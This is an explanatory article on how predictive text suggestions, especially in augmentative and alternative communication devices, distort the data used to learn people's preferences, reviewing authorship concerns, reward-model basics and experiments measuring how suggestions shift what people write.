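# Learning human preferences from speech and writing shaped by predictive suggestions

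## How predictive suggestions enter the data used to learn preferences

Predictive text software estimates what a person is likely to write next and offers it for them to insert. Phone keyboards offer single words, email programs finish sentences, and newer assistants draft whole replies. A suggestion is any text the software offers while someone is writing, and acceptance means inserting all or part of it. Developers collect the finished messages as evidence of how a person talks and what they like, and train later versions of the software on them. Assisted text, meaning text written while suggestions are visible, therefore mixes the person's wishes with the software's predictions of those wishes, and the wording doesn't show which is which.

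### Communication aids and their speed

People who cannot rely on speech alone have the most at stake. The tools and techniques they use are called augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, a practice guide from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), lists manual signs, picture boards, letter boards and speech-generating devices, which speak aloud what the user types or selects. Some users have a lifelong condition such as cerebral palsy. Others lose speech in adulthood, after a stroke or through amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively takes away muscle control. ASHA cites an estimate that about 5 million Americans and 97 million people worldwide may benefit from AAC, though not all of them would compose their messages as text.

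The access method, which is how a user enters choices into the device, largely sets the pace of conversation. Someone with enough hand control types on a keyboard or touchscreen. With eye gaze, a camera tracks the eyes, and the user selects a key by looking at it for a moment. A person with very little movement may depend on scanning, in which the device highlights letters, words or rows in turn and the user operates a switch, perhaps with a twitch or a puff of air, when the right one is highlighted.

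Speech runs above 150 words a minute, while text-based augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) can be as slow as 2 (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026, *It's Complicated*). People who type with one finger or by eye gaze usually reach 8 to 10 words a minute, and people who use switch scanning reach around 1.7 (Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson, 2025, *'What I Think about When I Type about Talking'*). At these rates, a ten-word sentence takes about four seconds to say, a minute or more to type by eye gaze, and nearly six minutes by switch. In conversation, a pause of more than three seconds feels awkward.

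A suggestion saves some people far more time than others. Seven suggested words save a switch user about four minutes, but someone typing 30 words a minute on a phone saves only fourteen seconds, minus the time it takes to read the suggestion. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) reports this difference in tests of SpeakFaster, a Google system that expands abbreviations into sentences. Nineteen people typing by hand gained no speed overall, while two men with ALS who typed by eye gaze went 29 to 60% faster than with their usual keyboards. Two people is a small sample, but the direction of the result makes sense. It also points to a problem, because the users who depend most on suggestions have the strongest reason to accept one that is only roughly right.

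### How a device chooses what to suggest

Behind the suggestions there is usually a language model, a program that gives every possible next word (or fragment of a word) a probability in light of the text so far. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

P(w1, w2, w3 | context) = P(w1 | context) × P(w2 | context, w1) × P(w3 | context, w1, w2)

The software finds high-scoring continuations, ranks them and displays the top few. Older n-gram models work from counts of short word sequences and typically use no more than four preceding words. Large language models can use hundreds, along with earlier turns of the conversation. In SpeakFaster, a user types initials such as "ishpitb" and gets five likely sentences, including "I saw him play in the bedroom". When Cai and colleagues simulated this on test dialogues, initials alone were enough for about two-thirds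 of the sentences if the model had the preceding conversation, and roughly half as many without it.

Ranking suggestions by likelihood can make them lopsided even when the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose a person describes meals as "lovely" 60% of the time and "awful" the other 40%, and a model has learned those odds exactly. A device that shows only the likeliest word will suggest "lovely" every time, unless the typed text makes "awful" more likely.

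The probabilities behind the suggestions also come from people's writing, which at first is seldom the user's own. Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, note that real AAC messages are hard to obtain for practical, ethical and privacy reasons. To adapt a model to AAC, they used web pages, film subtitles, text messages and everyday dialogues. A new user's first suggestions from such a model reflect what strangers tend to say.

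Longer suggestions tend to leave less of the message to the person. A word completion mostly saves keystrokes, since someone who has typed "restau" has usually settled on "restaurant". *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition* (Arnold, Gajos and Kalai, 2016) found that writers took single words as predictions of what they were about to type but took phrases as proposals, and that the phrases affected the content more. Because users often insert phrases they had not planned to type, *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases* (Arnold, Parvez and Kalai, 2017) adapts a language model to offer phrases that people are likely to accept, rather than to predict what they were going to write.

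In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) observed suggestions contributing to writers' ideas, wording and typing, sometimes all in one sentence. They asked 14 amateur writers to think aloud while reviewing films with help from a model trained on either favourable or hostile reviews. When one writer typed that the pacing was a little slow, the model trained on favourable reviews suggested adding "at times, but it's a very good movie". Another writer rejected a phrase praising a film's writing, but still took the topic from it and called the writing weird.

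Writers may contribute even less of the text when a system drafts the whole message. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), Fu, Newman and colleagues had 120 people play legislators' staff answering emails from constituents, a third of them without assistance. When the system drafted the whole reply, about 76% of the final text came from the draft, and in a quarter of cases the participant changed nothing. When it suggested sentences, 51% of the final text came from the suggestions. These percentages are crude measures of influence, since a draft may happen to match what the writer would have said.

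### How systems learn what a person wants

Preference learning means estimating what a person wants from their choices, ratings, edits or text, so that a system can act on the estimate. One simple form is fine-tuning: developers take a language model that already works and train it further on one person's writing. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, so as to raise the total log-probability of the messages in the log:

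log P(message 1; θ) + log P(message 2; θ) + …

A model that fits well reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If 70% of the logged remarks about food are favourable, roughly 70% of the remarks it produces about food will be favourable too. The formula doesn't account for whether the words came from the person or from a predictive suggestion.

*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictive text model trained on real conversation through augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). The lead author, a full-time AAC user who types on a phone and shows people the screen, logged the 19,764 messages he wrote during seven months of face-to-face conversation. The team cut each message after every word and trained the model to supply the rest. For example, it had to complete "hello," with "how are you?" and "hello, how" with "are you?" The lead author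 then used the model's suggestions in daily life for three months.

Other methods learn from choices. Show a person two outputs, A and B, and record which one they pick. A standard way to turn such picks into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, r, and sets

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

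The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score and predicts how likely a person is to pick A over B from the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of about 0.41 for A gives 60%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the predictions. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. These scores measure preference only if nothing else affects the choice. When A is a phrase on the screen and B is one that the person would have to spell out by eye gaze, the effort saved also affects the choice, so a plain Bradley–Terry fit gives A a higher score than preference alone would.

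A table of scores is no help with a sentence that nobody has compared with anything. Developers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that takes a situation and a candidate output and returns a score. For each recorded pair, training lowers

−log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

with the probability taken from the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers of chat assistants use such scores to steer further training towards outputs that people would rate highly, and an AAC device could use them to rank phrases. A bias in the recorded choices then spreads to sentences that no one ever judged.

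Recommender systems, which select videos, songs or products to show, learn largely from clicks. For a click to happen the item has to appear, the user has to notice it, and the user has to want it:

P(click) = P(shown) × P(noticed | shown) × P(clicked | noticed)

Clicks on recommended items depend on more than the user's preferences. An item that the system never shows gets no clicks, however much the user would have enjoyed it. Accepting a predictive suggestion is similar, except that a writer can always produce something the system didn't suggest. For people who type by eye gaze or with a switch, doing so takes a lot of time. In both settings, the system then learns from behaviour that its earlier outputs helped to shape, which engineers call a feedback loop.

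### One message, from thought to training data

In an invented example, an AAC user regularly comments on meals and outings, and 60% of the comments they mean to make are favourable. For now, a comment they "mean to make" is one that expresses the opinion they had in mind before anything appeared on the screen. The device always suggests a favourable comment. Today the soup was too salty, and the user wants to say so.

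The system can affect a message before the user types the first letter. In the study by Weinberg and colleagues, the lead author knew that his app stored everything, and within two weeks he noticed himself avoiding swear words, gossip and dark jokes. He once went back to an ordinary notes app to complain about a neighbour without leaving a record. A log could lack complaints about soup for the same reason, even if the system never made a suggestion.

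Suppose the person types "The soup was". The model ranks possible continuations by their likelihood, based on other people's writing or this person's earlier messages, and the device displays "delicious, thank you". The person can now enter that phrase with a single selection, while what they actually meant to say would still take many keystrokes.

A person who wants to say that food was too salty, but is offered the word "delicious", may type "too salty" anyway. They may also accept the praise because lunch is nearly over and the point is not worth a minute's work, or accept it and add a complaint. An acceptance therefore does not show that the words match what the person had in mind. When the lead author was describing a study to someone, the model completed his sentence with "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He found this accurate and accepted it, though he had not at first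 intended to say it. People disagree about whether such a sentence is fully the speaker's own.

The device then speaks the sentence and stores it, and later analysis is limited to what was stored. For each message, the app that Weinberg and colleagues built recorded how many words it had offered and how many the user took, but not the length of each suggestion. The team chose not to track rejections explicitly, because nearly every typed word brought up a suggestion and most went unused by design. Richer records are possible. *SpeakFaster Observer*, a case study, describes a tool for measuring the everyday typing of one consenting eye-gaze user with ALS, along with several consenting conversation partners. If a log keeps only finished text, a reader can't tell whether someone who said "The soup was delicious, thank you" loved the soup or gave up on complaining about it.

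Stored text can also shape new suggestions without retraining. GenieTalk, a prototype described by Waller and colleagues, keeps every sentence the user speaks through it and offers old ones again when they seem relevant. In SpeakFaster, the phrase a user selects becomes part of the context for predicting later turns, so choosing a phrase that praises the soup could affect what the device suggests about the dessert.

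Before any retraining, somebody decides which messages to keep. Weinberg and colleagues removed messages that the lead author did not want to disclose, and an automatic filter for offensive language removed 269. He reasonably doubted that a model would swear or make dark jokes at the right moment, but the filtering meant that the model learned from messages that were more polite than his actual conversation. The remaining messages are used for training, where the remark about the soup counts as one more example of how this person talks about food. It slightly raises the probability of praise, and repeated rounds of training can amplify this effect.

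The size of the problem varies greatly between users. Over three months of personalised suggestions, the lead author accepted words from them in 153 of 6,564 messages (about 2%), usually a single word. A log like his is almost entirely the user's own typing. Fu and colleagues studied email writers at the other extreme, who got three-quarters of their text from a draft. A switch user who is offered whole sentences may well be closer to these email writers, though that is a guess based on the effort of typing.

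Suppose a user comments on 100 occasions, intending to be favourable on 60 and unfavourable on 40, but predictive suggestions lead them to give praise on 10 of those 40. The log then contains 70 favourable comments and 30 unfavourable ones, so developers who count them or fine-tune a model on them will get 70%. The log may mark comments that include accepted words, but it doesn't identify the 10 that would otherwise have been complaints. Can the developers still recover the 60% from the log?

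## Choosing which version of intent to recover

The 60% in the soup example is based on what the person had in mind before the device displayed anything. Developers could reasonably want a number based on what the person would have typed with the suggestions hidden, what they would stand by on rereading it, or what they think of the food after reflection. These can differ, and a correction that recovers one may miss the others, so developers have to choose before they adjust any data.

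### Four versions of one remark

Suppose a friend cooks lunch for a user who types by eye gaze, then asks how it was. The user found the soup too salty but doesn't want to hurt the friend's feelings. The device suggests "The soup was delicious, thank you", and the user selects it. Four other answers could also be what the user meant.

| Target | Definition | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Message in mind | What the person meant to convey before any suggestion appeared | The soup was too salty, put kindly |
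| Unaided message | What the person would have entered in the same conversation, on the same device, with no suggestions visible | "salty" |
| Endorsed message | What the person accepts as their own after checking it, with the time and means to change it | "A bit salty for me, but thank you for cooking" |
| Considered view | What the person thinks after time, information and perhaps discussion | The salt hardly matters, but they would like a say in the menu |

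The message in mind is closest to the everyday meaning of "intent". Only the user has access to it, and they have to report it from memory after seeing the suggestion. It may not consist of words, since someone can know that the soup was salty and that the friend deserves thanks without having settled on a sentence. Long use of a device can shape it too. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AAC user who said that with practice "you hear it and start speaking in your head like the device".

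The unaided message is attractive to engineers because they can, at least sometimes, observe it directly by hiding the suggestions and recording what the user types.

A message counts as endorsed only if the user had an easy way to reject the suggested wording. People who type slowly often lack one, as Weinberg and colleagues note in their ten-month diary study, so a phrase selected mid-conversation is weaker evidence of endorsement. An endorsed message can include something the person hadn't planned to say but is glad to have said.

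The user's considered view takes the longest to obtain, and it may be about something other than soup. If months of suggested praise have changed the user's opinion of the food, the considered view will include that change.

### Why unassisted text is not a neutral standard

Typing takes AAC users so much time that they leave things out, so text typed without suggestions isn't necessarily truer to what they mean than text typed with them. By eye gaze, the endorsed sentence in the table takes a minute or more to type, while the single word "salty" takes about 7 seconds. Someone who types only "salty" may sound rude without meaning to.

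Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) report in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* that conversation through speech-generating devices consists mostly of one- or two-word turns, and that users often make up for the delay by using fewer words. One person Weinberg and colleagues interviewed about humour said that sometimes "you have to sacrifice what you would want to say". Another described noticing something funny halfway through typing a different sentence and being unable to mention it and still finish that sentence.

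People probably shorten or skip some kinds of message more than others. In the earlier example, the user had 60 favourable comments and 40 unfavourable ones in mind across 100 occasions. Suppose that with the suggestions hidden, the user still types 36 of the 40 complaints, because a complaint might get something changed, but only 30 of the 60 compliments. Then 30 of the 66 logged comments, or 45%, are favourable, compared with 70% in the assisted log. If the target is the message in mind, the estimate goes from 10 points too high with suggestions to 15 points too low without them.

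These numbers are invented, and for another user the difference could be in the opposite direction. If developers wanted to know what this person types unaided, 45% would be the correct answer.

Turning off predictions also leaves other features of the device in place, including the stored phrases that many users keep. Waller and colleagues describe how an old sentence rarely fits exactly and is difficult to edit, so the user either speaks it because it is good enough or retypes everything. Some text that looks unassisted is therefore a compromise too.

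### What AAC users have told researchers about authorship

In *The less I type, the better* (2023), Valencia, Cave and colleagues had 12 AAC users try live suggestions from a language model in three situations: extending a short reply, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. When a conversation partner asked "Hey, how is it going?" and the user typed "OK", the model offered four replies, including "It's going pretty OK" and "I'm doing well, thanks". A user who picks the second because it sounds friendlier leaves a record of feeling better than "OK".

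The participants thought that such phrases could save them time and physical and mental effort, but they wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences. Some suggestions were too formal for the situation. Valencia told Borgula (2023), in *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities*, that AAC users "really take pride in the authorship of their words" because their words show others their personality. A suggestion with the right content can therefore still be wrong for the person using it.

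Speed matters more for jokes than for most conversation, since a late joke usually fails. Weinberg and colleagues interviewed seven AAC users about humour, and five of them then tried joke-writing interfaces in role-played conversations of 6 to 12 minutes. The most automatic of the four interfaces used the last few sentences of the conversation to write a joke, which the user could speak, edit or replace with another. A second showed a transcript and let the user pick which remarks to build the joke on. The other two worked from keywords.

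The data only partly support the researchers' conclusion that AAC users will give up some control over their words when timing is critical. Of the four people who tried the automatic interface, two liked it best, mainly for its simplicity, and another had an eye-gaze keyboard covering the suggestions. But the transcript interface, which gave users more control, got the best ratings for timing and for matching what they wanted to say, though it came last for helpfulness. One participant asked the automatic interface for new jokes at least 24 times, edited and used three, and otherwise typed their own. In the interviews, four of the seven participants put expressiveness ahead of timing.

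In one of these sessions, the conversation turned to pineapple on pizza, and a participant let the automatic interface give her opinion. It described the combination as "unexpected, but strangely delicious". Letting the interface answer was reasonable for a joke, but the answer is very weak evidence of what she likes to eat. She may well have endorsed the sentence as a joke without endorsing the opinion in it, so a developer who asks users to review their messages needs to ask both whether they meant to send the message and whether they hold the opinion it expresses. When asked how well the interface had matched her intentions, she replied that it had matched them "and also influenced it".

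Waller and colleagues argue that reusing a person's own sentences, as GenieTalk does, protects authorship. They rely on the experience of their first author, who has used the prototype on and off since 2019. She said that using it was the first time she felt she was communicating "with my voice, not with someone else's text". She can also reuse part of an old sentence. For example, she might keep "I went home last night" from "I went home last night in a taxi" and add that the cat had brought home a bird.

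Her account is detailed, but she is one user and a researcher on the project, so other people's experience may differ. Reusing a person's old sentences also preserves their style better than it conveys their current opinion. For example, if a user praised the soup last month, reusing that sentence keeps their wording but may misstate their opinion of today's soup.

Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller (2024), in *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)*, put structured questions to a wider group, members of the AAC community at a UK conference. Participants expected many benefits, but also raised the biases of language models and the need for users to be the real authors of what their devices produce. Most supported a code of practice but did not agree on what it should contain. A conference session attracts people who already care about the subject,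 so the consultation is better evidence of which worries exist than of how common they are.

AAC users in these studies generally welcomed help with typing, as long as they could recognise the result as theirs. This favours the endorsed message over the unaided one. Treating every accepted word as the machine's also harms users socially. In *Let's Look Before We Leap*, Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), who work for the AAC software company AssistiveWare, point out that AAC users already face the assumption that someone else is the source of what they say.

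### The comparison with facilitated communication

Facilitated communication relies on that assumption. A helper holds the hand of a person with a communication impairment over a keyboard or letter board, supposedly to help them point. In blinded tests, the messages were overwhelmingly the helper's own. Several professional bodies, including the American Psychological Association, now advise against the technique or prohibit it.

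Griffiths and colleagues argue that some uses of language models resemble facilitated communication because listeners credit the user with words that came from elsewhere. They gave two demonstrations using ChatGPT. In one, the model answered a conversation partner's remarks about rain and a pub crawl with no user input. The replies passed for friendly chat but expressed nobody's opinions. In the other, the researchers supplied a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics and Manchester City, then typed "next" each time they wanted another remark. A relative or carer could write such a profile in good faith and get it wrong, and the device would keep repeating the error in the user's voice.

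The analogy holds well in both demonstrations. An automatic reply contains no information from the user, so a developer has no reason to count it as evidence of what the user wants. Remarks based on a profile are mainly evidence of what the profile's author believed.

The analogy is much weaker for someone who reads several candidates and picks one. A user who can choose one of four candidates or refuse them all conveys at most log2(5), or about 2.3, bits of information, which is very little for a whole sentence. It may still be enough, since a one-bit answer to "tea or coffee?" is entirely the person's own. The problem arises when no candidate is right and the alternative is spelling out the sentence by switch.

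A user who can read the suggestions can also wait, edit or type something else, whereas the helper in facilitated communication controls the movement itself. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They distinguish users who understand and choose a message from those who don't understand what the device is producing, and they don't claim that every device with a language model would become a new form of facilitated communication.

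Literacy makes this checking easier but isn't required. Preece, who uses AAC and does not read, wrote *Making my voice and owning its future* (2024) with Sullivan and other colleagues. The team combined sentences Preece had composed earlier with remarks from their discussions, in passages of about a hundred words. They then went over each passage together and rewrote it until Preece was satisfied. Help like this is slow, and a helper can influence the result. But Preece could hear a wrong word and object to it, which nobody can do when a device replies for them automatically.

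### When the intent forms during the conversation

Developers who try to recover a message assume that one existed. AAC devices have often followed a sender-receiver model, in which the user has a complete thought and the device transmits it. Many AAC researchers now prefer to describe meaning as co-constructed, or worked out together by the people in a conversation through questions, gestures, guesses and corrections.

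Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a speech therapist and a child looking at a photograph. The therapist asks how the child felt that day, and the child selects "nervous". The therapist asks who the story is about, and the child selects "me". The therapist then points to someone else in the picture, and the child selects "Mom". Together they have begun a story about a nervous day with the child's mother. Someone who saw only the three logged words could not reconstruct it, so a developer who wants to learn from such conversations also needs the partner's turns.

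An accepted suggestion is less of a joint product than what the therapist and child produced, so it still matters whose words it contains. The therapist asked open questions, the child could correct a wrong guess, and both knew who had contributed what. When a device speaks a suggested sentence, by contrast, the listener usually doesn't know which parts the user chose. This worry predates large language models. Pease and Griffiths (2026) recall in *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships* that critics of early word prediction complained that it was "putting words in people's mouths".

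Psychologists have a more general reason to doubt that people always have a finished preference to recover. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people compared pairs of gambles. One gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safe gamble but put a higher price on the risky one. If they had consulted a stored value for each gamble, their choices and prices should have ranked the gambles in the same order.

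Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to their attention. Asking for a price draws attention to the $16. A suggestion on the screen could have a similar effect. A user who reads "delicious" may think more about the soup's flavour and less about the salt.

The economist Charles Plott argued the opposing view in 1996, that people do have consistent preferences and may need practice to discover them. AAC users sometimes report already having a message in mind, as this view requires. One participant in the humour study by Weinberg and colleagues disliked waiting for suggestions that failed to match "what I was instantly thinking". The woman with the pineapple joke, by contrast, seems to have formed part of her intention as she went along.

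Both accounts are probably right about different messages. People usually know whether their soup was too salty, but they may have no settled opinion of the catering in general until somebody asks. If a person agrees with whichever the device offers, praise or criticism, there may be no single opinion to recover, and "undecided" would be a more accurate entry than any percentage.

Children who are learning to communicate through a device are a particularly clear case. Griffiths and colleagues say that these children need more time within a conversation to express something they already know. They also need more experiences and opportunities, over a much longer period, to work out what they think, especially about matters of opinion. Suggestions can shorten only the time needed for expression. Suppose a teacher asks how a child likes their new school and the device offers "I love my new school".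 Accepting it saves effort, but the child may then stop thinking about the question.

This concern comes from research on how children develop language, not from a trial of such suggestions. The concern is plausible enough that developers should leave these answers out of a preference record until the child has had a chance to return to the question. Adults who read well are in a different position, and Zisk and Niemeijer argue that these adults have the right to decide for themselves how much control to trade for speed.

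### Matching the target to the use

For next-word prediction, the unaided message is usually a sensible target, since the user can dismiss a wrong guess with little more than a glance. Unaided messages tend to be short, but this does limited harm when the device suggests one word at a time. It matters more when the device suggests whole sentences, because a model trained only on short messages will tend to suggest short ones.

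A model of someone's personal style should aim for messages that they endorse. Terse typing may be a habit the user likes or just the result of tiredness, and it is impossible to tell which from the text alone. One AAC user told Waller, first author of the GenieTalk study, that he would want to keep parts of his unusual syntax, which a developer might otherwise have corrected as errors. The simplest remedy is to show users samples of their own messages and ask which ones sound like them. Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, describe agency in conversation as taking part on time, keeping authorship and remaining recognisable as oneself. Speed therefore matters too, because a message that matches the user's style achieves only part of this if it arrives after the subject has changed.

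Decisions about medical treatment, money or where to live call for the person's considered view. The person needs time, information in a form they can use, and a chance to check the final wording. A suggested phrase they once accepted in conversation should count for very little. In an emergency, such as when someone reports chest pain, the people around them should instead act on what the person means right now and confirm it with a quick yes-or-no question. One risk of reflection is that whoever organises it can keep asking until the person gives the expected answer. Keeping the person's original statement next to the later one makes this easier to notice.

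Developers who train a general model on messages from thousands of people can't interview all of them about every sentence. If they used only unassisted text, the model would learn mainly from faster typists, because the people who depend most on suggestions produce the least text without them. A better target is the endorsed message. Developers can ask a sample of users from every access method to review some of their own text, and keep a record of which words came from suggestions. This review can establish that people accept the messages as theirs, but not how different those messages would have been if the device had suggested something else.

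## Measuring how far suggestions change what people write

To find out how much suggestions change people's messages, researchers need comparable messages from people who didn't see any. In the basic experiment, they randomly assign writers to see suggestions or not, give everyone the same task and compare the texts. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use suggestions may differ from those who don't, for instance by typing more slowly or caring less about exact wording.

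If Y is some measure of the text, such as the share of comments that are favourable, then

effect of suggestions = average Y with suggestions − average Y without

Each message is written either with suggestions or without them, so experiments measure an average effect over many messages and don't identify which ones the suggestions changed. Some experiments put each writer in a single condition. Others have each person write under every condition, in varying order, which keeps lasting differences between people from affecting the comparison but lets habits from one condition carry over to the next.

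The comparison measures how far the assisted message is from what the person would have written unaided, which may differ from what they had in mind. In the soup example, it would give an effect of 25 points (70% minus 45%), although the assisted log was only 10 points too favourable.

### Why copying tasks miss changes in content

Researchers have usually tested keyboards by giving people sentences to copy and timing them. Arnold (2020) notes in *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content* that every text-entry study at the leading conference on human-computer interaction in 2019 worked this way. Copying is a reasonable test of speed and accuracy, since everyone enters the same words.

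A copying test can't reveal effects on content, because the experimenter has already chosen the message. Someone who has to copy "The soup was too salty" will ignore the suggestion "delicious", or accept it by mistake and delete it. The same person might accept it when describing the soup in their own words at lunch. A device could therefore do very well on a copying test and still change much of what its users say.

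Experiments on content have people compose text instead. The task must allow different answers while keeping the texts similar enough to compare, which is why many of these studies use restaurant reviews, picture captions and short essays.

### Early experiments with phone keyboards

Suggestions can be biased towards praise even when developers try to prevent it. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018), the researchers trained a model on equal numbers of restaurant reviews at each star rating from one to five. They asked crowd workers to compare its phrases with what reviewers had written at the same point. At the start of a sentence, the workers judged the suggested phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. One possible reason is that even one-star reviews contain some positive phrases, such as "a friend recommended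 this to me". Single-word suggestions showed no clear bias.

The same researchers then tested whether the skew in the suggestions affects what people write. They had 38 people each review four restaurants on their own phones, two they had liked more than average and two they had liked less. Everyone named the restaurants and gave them star ratings before writing. For each review, the keyboard generated up to 400 candidate phrases and favoured either the most positive or the most negative, as long as they were reasonably likely in context. The instructions called the phrases "shortcuts" and stressed speed, so that people wouldn't take them as hints about what to say.

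Three raters scored the positive content of every sentence from 0 to 2, and its negative content on a separate scale. Positive content averaged 1.22 with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one. The 0.24 gap is 77% of the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating. Negative content didn't differ significantly between the two keyboards.

The experiment had no condition without suggestions, so the 0.24 is the difference between the two keyboards, not the difference from unassisted text. Even the "negative" keyboard's phrases were slightly positive on average, at 0.07 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.23 for the positive keyboard, so we can't infer from the study how hostile suggestions would affect writing. Participants commented more favourably on the positive keyboard, which is a reason not to rely on user satisfaction as a check for bias.

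Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, added the missing baseline of text written without suggestions. They asked 109 people to caption twelve photographs each: four with three suggested words always visible, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the model was confident. They called a word predictable if the model would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. The researchers could check this by replaying the finished caption through the model, so the measure applies equally to captions written without suggestions. Counting accepted words would not allow this comparison, because the count is always zero for unassisted text.

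Arnold gives the averages per caption:

| Suggestions | Total words | Predictable words | Unpredictable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never visible | 14.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Always visible | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Visible only when the model was confident | 13.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |

When suggestions were always visible, captions had about 1.1 fewer unpredictable words than those written without suggestions (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6). They also had 0.4 more predictable words, but that difference could be due to chance. The writing therefore became more predictable mainly because people used fewer unpredictable words. Showing only confident suggestions, as some commercial products do, didn't prevent this. Suggestions did help with spelling, since 73 of the 124 captions that contained typing errors were written without them.

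Suggested phrases influence content more than suggested single words do. Arnold's dissertation also gives figures for the 2016 comparison in which writers treated single words as predictions and phrases as proposals. Both keyboards in that study offered the same next words, but one also previewed the five words likely to follow. Writers inserted 45% of their words from suggestions when they saw phrases and 28% when they saw single words. The keyboard had already offered 63% of the words in the finished reviews when it showed phrases, compared with 51% when it showed single words. Typing speed barely differed. The analysis covers only 16 students. It also leaves out 19 reviews that writers composed almost entirely from suggestions, so it probably understates how much some people rely on them.

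These early results come from weak models. The review keyboards used n-gram models, and the captioning keyboard used a small neural network that had no access to the photographs. In pilot tests for the sentiment study, people tended to ignore suggested phrases that seemed irrelevant. Modern language models produce far fewer irrelevant suggestions, so they may well influence writing more.

### Experiments with newer language models

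In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, and randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions and the rest to write without them. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Suggestions of up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor.

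To compare the essays, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers arranged so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. They measured how alike two essays were by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Either group, or both, could have changed to produce this rise, so the researchers also compared assisted writers from one country with unassisted writers from the other. Suggestions brought Indian writers closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writers closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small, but the larger shift among Indian writers is consistent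 with the model's first suggestions, which were pizza or sushi as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival.

The significance tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although each essay appears in many pairs and only 118 people took part.

A separate test supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from an essay's embedding whether its writer was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for unassisted essays and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails, which don't call for mentioning food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" every time would have scored 55% on the assisted emails, so the classifier could barely tell the two groups apart, but there were only 65 of those emails. The researchers also checked whether the suggestions were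 only correcting grammar, and found that errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

The evidence that suggestions changed people's stated favourites is weaker. Three Indian writers who had suggestions chose sushi, and none of those without suggestions did. Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 unassisted essays (54%) and 16 of 36 assisted ones (44%). With groups this small, these differences could easily be due to chance. Favourites matter more than style for learning preferences from text, but this study doesn't establish how much suggestions changed them.

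What people know about the model also affects how much they rely on it. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, gave similar tasks to 149 people in India and the United States. Some first saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to questions about social issues, trust, security and religion. Seeing the chart reduced the share of text that came from the AI by 20% on average. An estimate of influence from one interface may therefore not hold after a redesign, even if the model stays the same. All the participants had suggestions, so the study does not measure how far any group was from its unassisted writing.

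Two other experiments from 2026 gave people a chat assistant instead of suggestions at the cursor. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a language model. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common with heavy use of the model. But participants chose how much to use it, and 28 of the 55 used it lightly or not at all. People with no strong view on money may have been more willing to let the model write. Comparing all 55 with the 45 who had no access would preserve the random assignment, though it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

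Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning 24 students to no access to a model, up to three short answers from one, or unlimited access. Essays from the unlimited group resembled the model's output more closely. With so few students, the study is best read as a trial of a good design.

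Abdulhai and colleagues also compared how writers revised 86 of their own essay drafts from 2021 with how three language models revised the same drafts. The models changed the meaning more than the writers did, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a grammar edit reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. An AAC device that expands a few typed words into a full sentence could introduce the same kind of error, and a tired user might not catch it.

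### Three ways a suggestion can change a message

A suggestion can influence someone who never accepts it. Suppose the device displays "delicious, thank you" to the user whose soup was too salty.

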